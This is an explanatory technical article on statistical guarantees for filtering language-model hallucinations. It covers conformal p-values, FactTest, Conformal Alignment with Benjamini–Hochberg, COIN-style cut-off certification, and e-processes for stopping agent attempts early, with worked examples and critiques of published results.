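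| Dataset | All answers: accuracy | SelfCheckGPT: accuracy | FactTest, plain entropy: accuracy | FactTest, semantic entropy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 36.7% | 53.6% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | 25.7% | 36.4% | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| WiCE | 64.7% | 66.4% | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| FEVER | 39.7% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 83.9% |

Kernel language entropy, which Nie and colleagues used only on the first two datasets, raised the ParaRel figure to 78.5 per cent.

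Part of FactTest's lead over SelfCheckGPT comes from its stricter cut-off. SelfCheckGPT's fixed cut-off of 0.5 is not tied to any error rate. In a separate experiment with Mistral-7B, it accepted 25 per cent of wrong answers on ParaRel and 46 per cent on HotpotQA. When Nie and colleagues applied FactTest's rule to SelfCheckGPT's own score on ParaRel, accuracy rose from 53.6 to 61.8 per cent. This gain accounts for about 8 of the 14 points between the two methods in the table.

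Some of the most impressive figures are calculated from very few answers. The paper reports accuracy gains of more than 40 points on WiCE and FEVER. On WiCE, LLaMA-13B's accuracy rose from 57 per cent to between 82 and 100 per cent with semantic entropy. With 15 samples, accuracy was 90 per cent and the missed-hallucination rate was 0.0024. The model gave about 413 wrong answers on the test set, so the test accepted one of them. At 90 per cent accuracy, this means the test accepted only ten of the 958 answers.

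In eight of the 78 combinations of model, dataset and score, the accepted answers were clearly less accurate than the unfiltered ones. The worst case was OpenLLaMA-7B on WiCE, where accuracy fell from 73 per cent to between 47 and 56 per cent with plain entropy. With five samples, the test accepted about 18 of 259 wrong answers (7 per cent) and about 18 of 699 correct ones (3 per cent). The model was more likely to be consistent when it was wrong, and a threshold rule cannot correct a score that tends to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones.

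### Why some error rates exceeded 5 per cent

The measured missed-hallucination rate was above 0.05 in ten of the 78 combinations, with a maximum of 0.0694. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a share δ of calibration sets to give too high a rate, though Nie and colleagues do not report the δ they used. The measured rate also varies with the test questions. The maximum comes from the 18 wrong answers on WiCE mentioned above, where a true rate of 5 per cent would give 13 on average and 18 or more about one time in ten.

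Chance is a less convincing explanation for the FEVER results, because FEVER has many more questions. LLaMA-7B gave about 6,400 wrong answers, and the test accepted 5.98 per cent of them when it used plain entropy over five samples. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a rate that high would occur in fewer than one in a thousand test sets. At an alpha of 0.10, seven of the nine FEVER results with semantic entropy exceeded the limit, by up to 1.4 percentage points. These nine results are not independent because they share the same questions, but the pattern suggests that FEVER's calibration and test questions differ systematically.

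### Scoring a closed model with open ones

Some of these scores need token probabilities, which companies often do not reveal. Nie and colleagues therefore tested OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o mini with scores from other models. GPT-4o mini answered each question, and OpenLLaMA-7B or OpenLLaMA-13B answered the same question repeatedly to produce the certainty score. The calibration set consisted of questions that GPT-4o mini had answered wrongly.

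The guarantee holds even when the score comes from another model, but the test has power only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. On ParaRel, GPT-4o mini was right on 52.8 per cent of all questions and on 77 to 86 per cent of accepted ones, with missed-hallucination rates between 0.03 and 0.05. The gain on WiCE was smaller, from 75.7 per cent to between 77 and 87 per cent. At an alpha of 0.10, using OpenLLaMA-7B's scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ParaRel from 66 to 83 per cent.

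But a score computed this way contains no information about what GPT-4o mini wrote. If GPT-4o mini makes a mistake on a question that is easy for the open model, the test will accept the mistake.

### A third of the accepted answers are wrong

When the missed-hallucination rate is 5 per cent, much more than 5 per cent of accepted answers can be wrong. In the ParaRel results for OpenLLaMA-3B, using plain entropy over 15 samples, the missed-hallucination rate was 0.0513, but only 67.28 per cent of accepted answers were correct. The model's overall accuracy was 36.66 per cent.

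The model was wrong on 63.34 per cent of questions, and the test accepted 5.13 per cent of those wrong answers, which is 3.25 per cent of all questions. These wrong answers made up 32.72 per cent of the accepted ones. The accepted answers were therefore 3.25/32.72, or 9.9 per cent, of the total. In numbers of questions:

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 373 | 1,674 | 2,047 |
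| Wrong answers | 181 | 3,356 | 3,537 |
| All answers | 554 | 5,030 | 5,584 |

The system answers about a tenth of the questions, and about a third of those answers are wrong. It also withholds 82 per cent of the model's correct answers.

The paper's appendix roughly confirms this. It reports that 0.86 of correct answers are refused, where the calculation gives 0.82, so the system would answer about 8 per cent of questions instead of 10. The published figures do not fit together exactly, but the figure of one third wrong follows from the accuracy alone. For kernel language entropy on ParaRel, the appendix lists four answer rates between 18 and 20 per cent at an alpha of 0.10, and the same calculation comes within a percentage point of each.

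A better certainty score improves the test considerably. Nie and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations and used its output as the score. With alpha still at 0.05, the test then accepted 65 per cent of OpenLLaMA-3B's correct answers on ParaRel, and 85 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. They report a missed-hallucination rate of 0.04, although the other two figures imply about 0.07.

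A more accurate model helps too. Fine-tuning raised OpenLLaMA-3B's accuracy on ParaRel to 62 per cent. FactTest with semantic entropy then answered 17 per cent of questions at an alpha of 0.05, and 94 per cent of those answers were right. At an alpha of 0.15, it answered 46 per cent of questions with 90 per cent accuracy. R-Tuning, which trains a model to state whether it is sure of its answer, answered 37 per cent with 87 per cent accuracy.

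The original model makes so many mistakes that, at this missed-hallucination rate, no score could bring the share of wrong answers among those accepted down to 5 per cent. Even if the test accepted all 2,047 correct answers, it would also accept 181 wrong ones, so 8 per cent of accepted answers would be wrong. A user who wants at most 5 per cent of the answers they see to be wrong needs a test that bounds that share directly, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets out to do.

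## Limiting the share of wrong answers among those accepted

Nurses who use the hospital chatbot see only the doses that the system accepts, so they need to know what share of those doses is wrong. FactTest does not limit that share. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) argue for a guarantee about the outputs that people use. Such a guarantee limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong outputs among those accepted.

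Their method adapts conformalized selection, which Jin and Candès (2022) designed in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* to shortlist, for example, job applicants or drug candidates. The paper gives an extreme example of how unreliable one-option prediction sets can be. In a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, only 3 per cent are active. Jin and Candès built prediction sets with 90 per cent coverage and shortlisted every molecule whose set contained only "active". About four out of five shortlisted molecules were inactive. When they raised coverage to 99 per cent, more than 35 per cent of the shortlist was still inactive.

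### How Conformal Alignment works

The tester needs reference cases, which are prompts with trusted answers, and a quality measure that compares the model's output with the trusted answer. An output is substandard if its quality is at or below a chosen threshold. The null hypothesis is that each new output is substandard, so the method, like FactTest, treats an output as substandard unless the evidence indicates otherwise.

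Nobody knows the quality of a new output, so the tester has to predict it. The tester

1. measures the quality of the model's output on every reference case;
2. splits the reference cases at random into a training set and a calibration set;
3. trains a predictor of quality, such as a logistic regression, on the training set, using scores like semantic entropy and lexical similarity;
4. applies the predictor to the calibration cases and to the new outputs;
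5. computes a p-value for each new output;
6. decides on the whole batch of new outputs together.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of substandard calibration cases with predicted quality at least as high as the new output's) / (n + 1),

where n counts all the calibration cases, good ones included. Suppose 60 of 199 calibration cases are substandard, and eight of those 60 have a predicted quality at least as high as the new output's. The p-value is 9/200, or 0.045. A test calibrated only on wrong answers, as FactTest is, would divide by 61 instead and get 0.148.

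The larger denominator changes the p-value's guarantee to a joint one. Bai and Jin (2026) explain in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that the probability that an output is substandard and also has a p-value at or below t is at most t. If the new output is pooled with the n calibration cases, at most t(n + 1) members of the pool can be substandard and rank high enough among the substandard ones to have a p-value at or below t. Under exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so the probability that it is one of these is at most t.

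Among substandard outputs, however, the share with a p-value at or below t can be much larger than t. For example, if 30 per cent of outputs are substandard, up to a third of those can have a p-value at or below 0.10.

The p-values also have a maximum, which is 61/200 in the example. If only 5 per cent of a model's outputs were substandard, hardly any p-value would exceed 0.05, and with alpha at 0.10 the method would accept every output. This would be correct, since the unfiltered outputs already meet the target.

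### Ten outputs with alpha at 0.1

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. For a batch of m outputs, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. The tester then accepts the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Continuing with the same 199 calibration cases, suppose ten new outputs give these results:

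| Rank k | Substandard cases rated at least as high | p-value | Threshold | Estimated share wrong if the top k are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.03 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 0.040 | 0.04 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 9.0% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.080 | 0.06 | 13.3% |
| 7 | 23 | 0.120 | 0.07 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 35 | 0.180 | 0.08 | 22.5% |
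| 9 | 47 | 0.240 | 0.09 | 26.7% |
| 10 | 57 | 0.290 | 0.10 | 29.0% |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the tester accepts the top five outputs, including the third, even though its p-value is above its threshold.

The last column shows the reasoning behind the thresholds. A p-value of 0.045 is a slightly high estimate of the share of all outputs that are substandard and rated at least as high as the fifth one. In a batch of ten, that comes to 0.45 substandard outputs among the five accepted, or 9 per cent. Accepting a sixth output would raise the estimate to 0.8 in six, or about 13 per cent, which is over the limit.

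A tester who compared each p-value with 0.10 separately would accept that sixth output. The Bonferroni method, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every output, would accept only one.

These are the uncorrected thresholds that Magesh and colleagues avoided when combining several scores. The p-values of different outputs also depend on one another, because they share a calibration set, but Jin and Candès proved that the FDR still stays at or below alpha. For Conformal Alignment, the theorem requires that no two predicted qualities are equal and that each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, whatever the other new cases are.

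Whether an output is accepted depends on the other outputs in its batch. If the fourth and fifth outputs had p-values of 0.20 instead, the tester would accept only the top two and refuse the third, even though nothing about the third had changed.

### An average over batches

The FDR is an average over many batches and calibration sets, and a batch in which the tester accepts nothing counts as having no errors. A procedure could therefore have an FDR of 10 per cent even if it accepts nothing in 80 per cent of batches and half the outputs it accepts in the other 20 per cent are wrong. In the example, five outputs are accepted, so the actual share of wrong ones can be 0 or 20 per cent but not 10 per cent.

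An individual accepted answer can therefore have less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. Suppose a large batch yields 100 accepted answers, of which 80 are clear cases with a 2 per cent error rate and 20 are borderline cases with a 40 per cent error rate. About 9.6 of the 100 are wrong, which meets the 10 per cent target, but each borderline answer has only a 60 per cent chance of being right.

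The guarantee is much weaker for a batch of one, as when a chatbot decides on each answer as it arrives. The share of wrong outputs is then 1 if the tester accepts a bad output and 0 otherwise, so the FDR is the probability that an output is both bad and accepted. If the system accepts answers to 20 per cent of questions, an FDR of 10 per cent would allow half of the accepted answers to be wrong.

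An alternative is to limit the selective risk, which is the expected number of wrong accepted outputs divided by the expected number accepted. Gui and colleagues prefer the FDR because, when all of a model's outputs are wrong, a procedure can limit the selective risk only by never accepting anything. In large batches, the two measures are nearly equal.

### Results on questions and X-ray reports

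Gui and colleagues tested the method with two open models, OPT-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat, on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA. They labelled answers using a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, as Li and colleagues did. The predictor used scores from 20 sampled answers and the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Each batch had 500 questions, and they averaged the results over 500 runs.

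On TriviaQA, the measured false discovery rate (FDR) followed the target closely until the target was loose enough to allow every answer to be accepted. With alpha at 0.05, power, the share of correct answers accepted, was about 50 per cent for Llama-2, which was wrong on no more than a quarter of questions, and close to zero for OPT, which was wrong on about half.

They also tried accepting an answer whenever the model's estimate of its own chance of being correct was at least 1 − α. This rule exceeded the intended FDR and still accepted fewer of the correct answers. When they trained the predictor on one score at a time, scores based on how many words the sampled answers share were the most powerful, ahead of the model's estimate of its own correctness.

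For the radiology test, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 43,300 chest X-rays to write reports. Software converted each report into 14 findings, and a generated report counted as sound if at least 12 matched the radiologist's. The FDR again stayed at the target, with lower power than for the questions. A sound report can be wrong about two findings, so a doctor might not accept that definition. Gui and colleagues note that the software's scores can differ from human evaluation.

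They recommend about 500 reference cases. Increasing the number to 2,000 raised power only slightly, mainly at small values of alpha, and made the results less variable. In these experiments 70 per cent of the cases were used for tuning and training, so 500 cases left 150 for calibration, and 100 cases left only 30.

With 30 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. At an alpha of 0.05, the procedure therefore accepts either at least 323 of the 500 answers or none. With 150 calibration cases, the smallest number of answers it can accept, other than none, falls to 67.

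### Smaller samples, streams and graded errors

*ACS* (2025) describes an interactive version of conformalized selection. On the same two question datasets, the original and interactive versions both kept the FDR at the target. The interactive version had more power, most clearly with only 100 labelled examples and a predictor that needs a lot of data.

*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends the approach to answers that arrive one after another. In experiments with Llama-2, the method used 400 questions to train the predictor and another 400 for calibration, and it kept most of the high-quality answers in the stream.

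Bai and Jin replace p-values with e-values so that errors can have degrees. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. For a single output, their procedure comes down to a simple rule. Every calibration error gets a severity between 0 and 1, and the tester accepts the new output if

(1 + total severity of calibration errors that look no more suspect than the new output) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

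If all severities are 0 or 1, this rule is the same as the earlier p-value test. With 99 calibration reports and nine minor errors of severity 0.5 in the relevant range, the left side is 0.055. It would be 0.10 if each counted as a full error. The rule limits the average severity per question, counting refused outputs as zero. A version for batches limits the average severity per accepted output. On X-ray reports with only 100 calibration cases, both versions kept the measured risk near or below the target.

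E-values are also useful when a user chooses alpha after seeing the results, which can void a guarantee based on p-values. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon and Pandeva, 2025) uses e-values to provide a somewhat different kind of guarantee that still holds in this case.

### Testing the cut-off instead of the output

Many recent methods calibrate one fixed cut-off and apply it to every later answer. This suits a chatbot, which has to answer questions as they arrive rather than in batches. For each possible cut-off, *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts how many calibration answers would be accepted and how many of those are wrong. It then computes an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted answers, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on the binomial distribution. If four of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the limit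 at 95 per cent confidence is 8.9 per cent, and if five are wrong it is 10.2 per cent. With alpha at 0.10, the cut-off would therefore pass with four errors but fail with five. COIN uses the loosest cut-off that passes.

The guarantee limits the selective risk. Like FactTest's guarantee, it holds for the particular calibration set with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires independent cases, whereas Conformal Alignment requires only exchangeable ones.

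COIN reports no p-values, but its calculation is equivalent to a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the cut-off's error rate exceeds alpha, and the p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the rate were alpha. COIN's upper limit on the error rate is at or below alpha exactly when this p-value is at or below δ. The p-value applies to the rule for accepting answers and doesn't measure whether any single answer is wrong.

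A tester who tries many cut-offs and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that did well by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* therefore fixes a list of cut-offs in advance and provides a guarantee that holds for whichever one the tester selects. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof-checking software Lean to decide which mathematical answers to accept, applies a Bonferroni correction to such a list. It also offers a version that needs no correction because it chooses the cut-off on one dataset and certifies it on another.

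*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same limit to a language model that grades other models' answers, and accepts a cut-off only if every stricter one also passes. The search has to start from a cut-off that accepts a few dozen cases, because with only ten accepted, the upper limit on the error rate is still 26 per cent even if none are wrong.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates the minimum amount of calibration data needed to test ten cut-offs with 90 per cent confidence. A cut-off must accept at least 44 calibration answers to certify an error rate of at most 10 per cent, or at least 13 for 30 per cent. At these minimums, every accepted answer must be correct.

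*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses a simple total instead of a confidence limit. Each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α to the total and each accepted correct answer subtracts α, so the total is at or below zero exactly when the error rate is at or below α. The method also adds a small correction, equivalent to about one extra wrong answer. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. With α at 0.15, the system answered 46 per cent of CoQA questions with a measured error rate of 14.3 per cent, and 59 per cent of medical questions with an error rate of 13.8 per cent. The shares of questions answered were 6 to 7 percentage points higher than with a confidence limit based on Hoeffding's inequality.

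Hoeffding's inequality makes an easy opponent, as a calculation for a cut-off that accepts 100 calibration answers shows. With alpha at 0.15, the methods tolerate these numbers of wrong answers among the 100:

| Method | Wrong answers tolerated |
|---|---|
| Conformal Alignment, if the new batch has the same acceptance rate | 14 |
| Lin and Dong | 14 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% confidence, one cut-off | 8 |
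| Clopper–Pearson, 95% confidence, Bonferroni over ten cut-offs | 6 |
| Hoeffding, 95% confidence, one cut-off | 2 |

The stricter rules accept fewer answers in exchange for a guarantee that applies to the specific calibration set in use. In simulations, Bai and Jin likewise found that methods based on Hoeffding's inequality and similar bounds accepted far fewer cases than their own method, which they did not compare with the much tighter Clopper–Pearson limit.

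Wang and colleagues report that COIN retains significantly more correct answers than Conformal Alignment, and they attribute this to the Benjamini–Hochberg step, which they say rejects many correct answers. The table makes that explanation doubtful. With the same scores and calibration data, Conformal Alignment should accept more answers than COIN, because it allows more errors. COIN's advantage more likely comes from better scores, or from using all its labelled data for calibration, whereas Conformal Alignment uses some of its own to train a predictor.

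### Very low error rates

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim for a much lower error rate, 1.5 per cent, on competition mathematics. Their system, PriceCheck, has a model solve the problem again several times and accepts an answer if enough of the new solutions agree with it. They test 23 such acceptance rules with binomial p-values and a Bonferroni correction. Of the rules that pass, they use the one that accepts the most answers.

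The data were 2,326 answers from five versions of one model, and 99 of those answers were wrong. PriceCheck accepted 76.1 per cent of answers on average, and the error rate on held-out answers stayed below 1.5 per cent in all 15 splits of the data. The best alternative, a language model prompted to judge the answers, accepted 71.9 per cent. Rules based on the answering model's own confidence did not pass the test at any target.

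The splits reuse the same 99 wrong answers, so they are not 15 independent confirmations. The binomial test also assumes that the answers are independent, but the five versions attempted the same 500 problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and counting each problem only once widened their error limits. When they also allowed for how they had chosen the 23 rules, only 10 of 20 repetitions passed at 1.5 per cent.

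Lower targets require more calibration data. Even with no errors, a rule must accept at least 406 calibration answers to pass at 1.5 per cent and 1,224 to pass at 0.5 per cent. Ten of the 15 splits set aside half the problems for testing, which left about 1,160 answers for calibration, so no rule could pass at 0.5 per cent in those splits.

### A limit for one question, or no limit

All these guarantees average over questions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) instead presents a method that samples answers to one question until it can determine whether the model's hallucination rate on that question is below a limit. Its confidence limits remain valid however often the tester checks the data. If the rate is low enough, the system returns the next answer, and otherwise it abstains. By the published formula, certifying a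 rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 samples with no hallucinations. The method also needs a way to recognize a hallucination in each sample, which is the problem the other tests are meant to solve.

Asking the model to abstain when unsure needs no calibration data. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, list the information that a question requires and rate their confidence in each item. The models answered only if the average rating was at least 0.90. On 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, they answered 87.6 per cent and got 10.3 per cent of those wrong, compared with 13.1 per cent when they had to answer everything. They would have answered correctly in about 69 per cent of the cases they refused. The 10.3 per cent error rate was known only after the answers were marked, and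 the method does not guarantee a similar rate on other questions.

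## Outputs with many claims or steps

A chatbot's biography of a scientist may contain 20 separate claims, some right and some wrong. Suppose all 20 are correct and a detector tests each one at alpha = 0.05. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 20 claims pass is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. With 100 correct claims, that chance rises to 99.4 per cent.

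The Bonferroni method would test each of the 20 claims at 0.0025, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent. But a conformal p-value that small requires at least 399 calibration claims, and the stricter threshold makes hallucinated claims much harder to detect.

### Testing 300 claims at once

*GridAnchor*, which checks automated control of energy networks, must test about 300 claims every 15 minutes. In the main simulation, one model forecasts demand and available renewable power at 97 points of a rural network, and another estimates the voltage at each point. A small language model then determines how much power to store and how much renewable output to cut, and predicts the effects. Bahi and Masrur, who designed the system, count a numerical claim as hallucinated if it differs from the true value by more than a set tolerance, such as 1 per cent of the normal voltage.

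A neural network scores each claim by how badly it fits the measurements and the physics of the electrical network. For example, the forecast demand implies certain voltages, and the scores rise if the estimated voltages differ from these. The system ranks each score among the scores of sound claims of the same type to get a conformal p-value.

Calibrating separately for each type brings the types' false-alarm rates much closer together. When Bahi and Masrur used one calibration set for all six types and tested at 0.05, the overall false-alarm rate was exactly 5 per cent, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6 to 26 per cent. With a calibration set for each type, they ranged from 4.8 to 7.7 per cent.

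The system then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the p-values in a step, with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.10. Since the null hypothesis is that a claim is sound, the FDR is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged claims. Testing each claim separately at 0.10 would produce about 30 false alarms in a step with 300 sound claims. When Bahi and Masrur tested claims this way, the FDR was 98 per cent.

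### Sound claims beside a hallucinated one

In steps where the researchers had injected no hallucinations, the false-alarm rate for single claims tested at 0.05 was 5.07 per cent, and the false discovery rate (FDR) was 10.7 per cent, close to the target. But in steps with injected hallucinations, the tests flagged 16.7 per cent of the sound claims, and the FDR was 46.8 per cent.

The guarantee fails there because the score of a claim depends on the other claims. A false demand forecast implies the wrong voltages, which makes a correct voltage estimate look suspicious. The calibration claims came from steps without this effect, so they are not exchangeable with sound claims that appear alongside a hallucinated one. The FDR guarantee also assumes that the claims in a step are independent given the calibration data, which Bahi and Masrur call an idealization.

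Flags are more reliable for a whole message, which is everything one model reports in a step. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, *GridAnchor* detected 81 per cent of hallucinated messages. A simpler detector, trained to recognize normal messages, detected 77 per cent. A method that repeats each model's work and compares the results detected 86 per cent when given the tolerances used for labelling. *GridAnchor* did not differ significantly from either on the main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve.

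Mistakes the models made on their own were harder to catch. With alpha at 0.05, the system flagged only 27 per cent of those in demand forecasts, because an error at one location barely affects the measurements.

Much of the evidence here comes from the laws of physics, which have no equivalent in a biography written by a chatbot. The claims in the energy network are numbers in fixed positions, and a simulator provides the true values. For a biography, someone would have to split the text into claims, sort them by type and label enough correct claims of each type. The language model in the simulation had only 0.83 million parameters, so its errors may not resemble those of a chatbot. But the problem with neighbouring claims could well arise in text too. If a model invents an employer for the scientist, any score that depends on the surrounding text may also change for the true sentences nearby.

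### Checking an output while it grows

Some outputs take many steps to produce, and stopping a failing attempt early saves time and computation. But a tester who computes a p-value after every step and stops the model as soon as one is at or below 0.05 will stop too many sound attempts, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose each step adds an independent, normally distributed piece of evidence, and the tester computes a standard two-sided p-value from the running total after each step. The probability that a sound attempt has had a p-value of 0.05 or less at some point is 19 per cent after ten steps and 25 per cent after 20. These probabilities are lower than for independent tests because consecutive totals share most of their evidence. They still rise with each step, and a false alarm would be certain if the attempt never ended.

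A tester who knew the number of steps in advance could divide alpha among them, but the number may vary between attempts. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends e-values for this kind of problem because they remain valid when multiplied across successive steps.

### E-values and e-processes

An e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so by Markov's inequality it is 20 or more with probability at most 1/20. In general, rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/alpha gives a test at level alpha.

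An e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers, one for each step, that gives a valid e-value whenever the tester stops, even if the decision to stop depends on everything seen so far. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) explains it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at each step. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, so great wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis.

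Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the gambler's wealth reaches 1/alpha at any step is at most alpha. For alpha = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 and otherwise plays until the attempt ends. The expected final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability P, those cases contribute at least 20 × P to the expected wealth, so P is at most 1/20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this result, Ville's inequality, as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times.

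An e-value e converts to a p-value by the formula

p = min(1, 1/e),

which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives in a review of statistical methods. Because Ville's inequality covers every step, the tester can use the highest value of the e-process so far, and the p-value then never rises.

The same review describes a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, which controls the FDR however the claims depend on one another. With m claims, it rejects the k null hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number such that the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk). This requires large e-values. With 300 claims and α = 0.10, flagging a single claim requires an e-value of at least 3,000. The procedure also would not help with sound claims beside a hallucinated one, because numbers computed from the wrong calibration data are not valid e-values.

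### Five steps with a likelihood ratio

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply e-processes to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches and calculations. A separate model, the verifier, scores the attempt after each action. The null hypothesis is that the attempt will end in a correct answer. The evidence against it after t steps is the likelihood ratio

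M_t = p_wrong(s_1, …, s_t) / p_right(s_1, …, s_t),

where s_1 to s_t are the scores so far, p_wrong is their probability density in attempts that end in a wrong answer, and p_right is their density in attempts that end in a correct one.

In an invented example, the verifier gives one of three verdicts at each step. For simplicity, we assume the verdicts are independent of each other given whether the attempt will succeed.

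| Verdict | Probability if the answer will be right | Probability if it will be wrong | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Doubtful | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Each verdict multiplies the likelihood ratio by its factor. If the answer will be right, the average factor is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4, which is 1, so the game is fair. The average is 1 for any likelihood ratio, because multiplying each verdict's factor by its probability under p_right gives its probability under p_wrong, and these probabilities add up to 1.

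| Step | Verdict | Likelihood ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Doubtful | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Good | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Bad | 10.3 | 0.097 |
| 5 | Bad | 41.1 | 0.024 |

With alpha at 0.05, the threshold is 20, so the tester stops the agent after step 5.

This threshold is stricter than necessary for short attempts. Over five steps, it flags only 1.3 per cent of attempts that will succeed and 39 per cent of those that will fail. The proof allows for gamblers who stop at exactly 20, but here the ratio jumps from 10.3 to 41.1, and many attempts end with some wealth left but less than the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold if the tester commits to a maximum number of steps. With a five-step limit in this example, a threshold of 9 would flag 4.5 per cent of successful attempts and 60 per cent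 of failing ones.

Many correct steps at the start of an attempt can delay detection. In the example, the ratio is 0.014 after five good verdicts, and reaching 20 then takes six bad verdicts in a row, compared with three from the start. The example assumes that bad verdicts are equally likely at every step of a failing attempt, but a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence can allow for errors that begin late.

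*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) covers late errors within a single text. It treats the start of a hallucinated passage as a change point and studies how many hallucinated tokens reach the user before an alarm, at a fixed false-alarm rate. It uses a CUSUM, a running total of evidence that resets to zero instead of going negative, so accurate text early on does not delay a later alarm. With these resets, the threshold of 1/alpha no longer applies.

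### When the likelihood ratio is an estimate

The true densities of a verifier's scores are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step, usually a logistic regression, to predict from the scores so far whether the final answer will be correct. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is the odds that the answer will be wrong given the scores, multiplied by the overall odds that an answer is correct. If 60 per cent of answers are correct and the classifier gives the current one a 20 per cent chance of being correct, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6.

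The exact guarantee requires the ratio to have an expected value of at most 1 when the answer will be right, and an estimated ratio may not meet this condition. If the estimates are always twice the true ratio, an estimate of 20 corresponds to a true ratio of 10, and the limit on false alarms rises from 5 to 10 per cent. A different classifier supplies the estimate at each step, so the expected value of the next estimate may also not equal the current estimate, as a fair game requires.

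E-valuator restores a guarantee by setting the threshold from data. It trains the classifiers on half of the labelled attempts. From the other half, it takes the attempts that ended in a correct answer and records the highest estimated ratio that each one reached at any step. It uses these maxima as calibration scores and computes the threshold from them with the binomial formula that FactTest uses. An attempt's ratio exceeds the threshold at some step exactly when its maximum does, so a single test covers all the steps.

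This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most alpha for all but a share δ of calibration sets. The guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, whether or not they form an e-process, so the likelihood ratio affects only the power. However, the method needs more labelled data. To keep the average false-alarm rate to at most 5 per cent, Sadhuka and colleagues set alpha to 0.045 and δ to 0.005, which requires at least 116 correct attempts just to set the threshold.

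### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six datasets of mathematics and other questions. They used 20 per cent of the attempts for calibration and repeated the analysis over 50 random splits. The verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate at or below alpha on every dataset. The results on HotpotQA with alpha at 0.4 show what the alternatives gave up:

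| Method | False-alarm rate | Failing attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, flagged below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/alpha | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The method in the second row uses a threshold of 1/alpha at every step except the last, where it draws a lower threshold at random to gain power. This procedure would be valid with the true likelihood ratio, but with the estimated ratio it raised too many false alarms on four of the six datasets.

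An alpha of 0.4 is also much too lenient for most uses, since it allows the tester to stop two out of five attempts that would have succeeded. Even when early stopping works well, it can lower accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator cut token use to 84 per cent, but the agent's accuracy fell from 57 to 49 per cent.

Correcting the verifier's probabilities does not solve the problem, as Sadhuka and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a verifier gives 99 per cent of attempts a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the rest a 50 per cent chance, and both figures are accurate. A rule that flags every attempt given a chance of 1 per cent or less would then flag about half of the successful ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 995 succeed, and 495 of those have the lower score.

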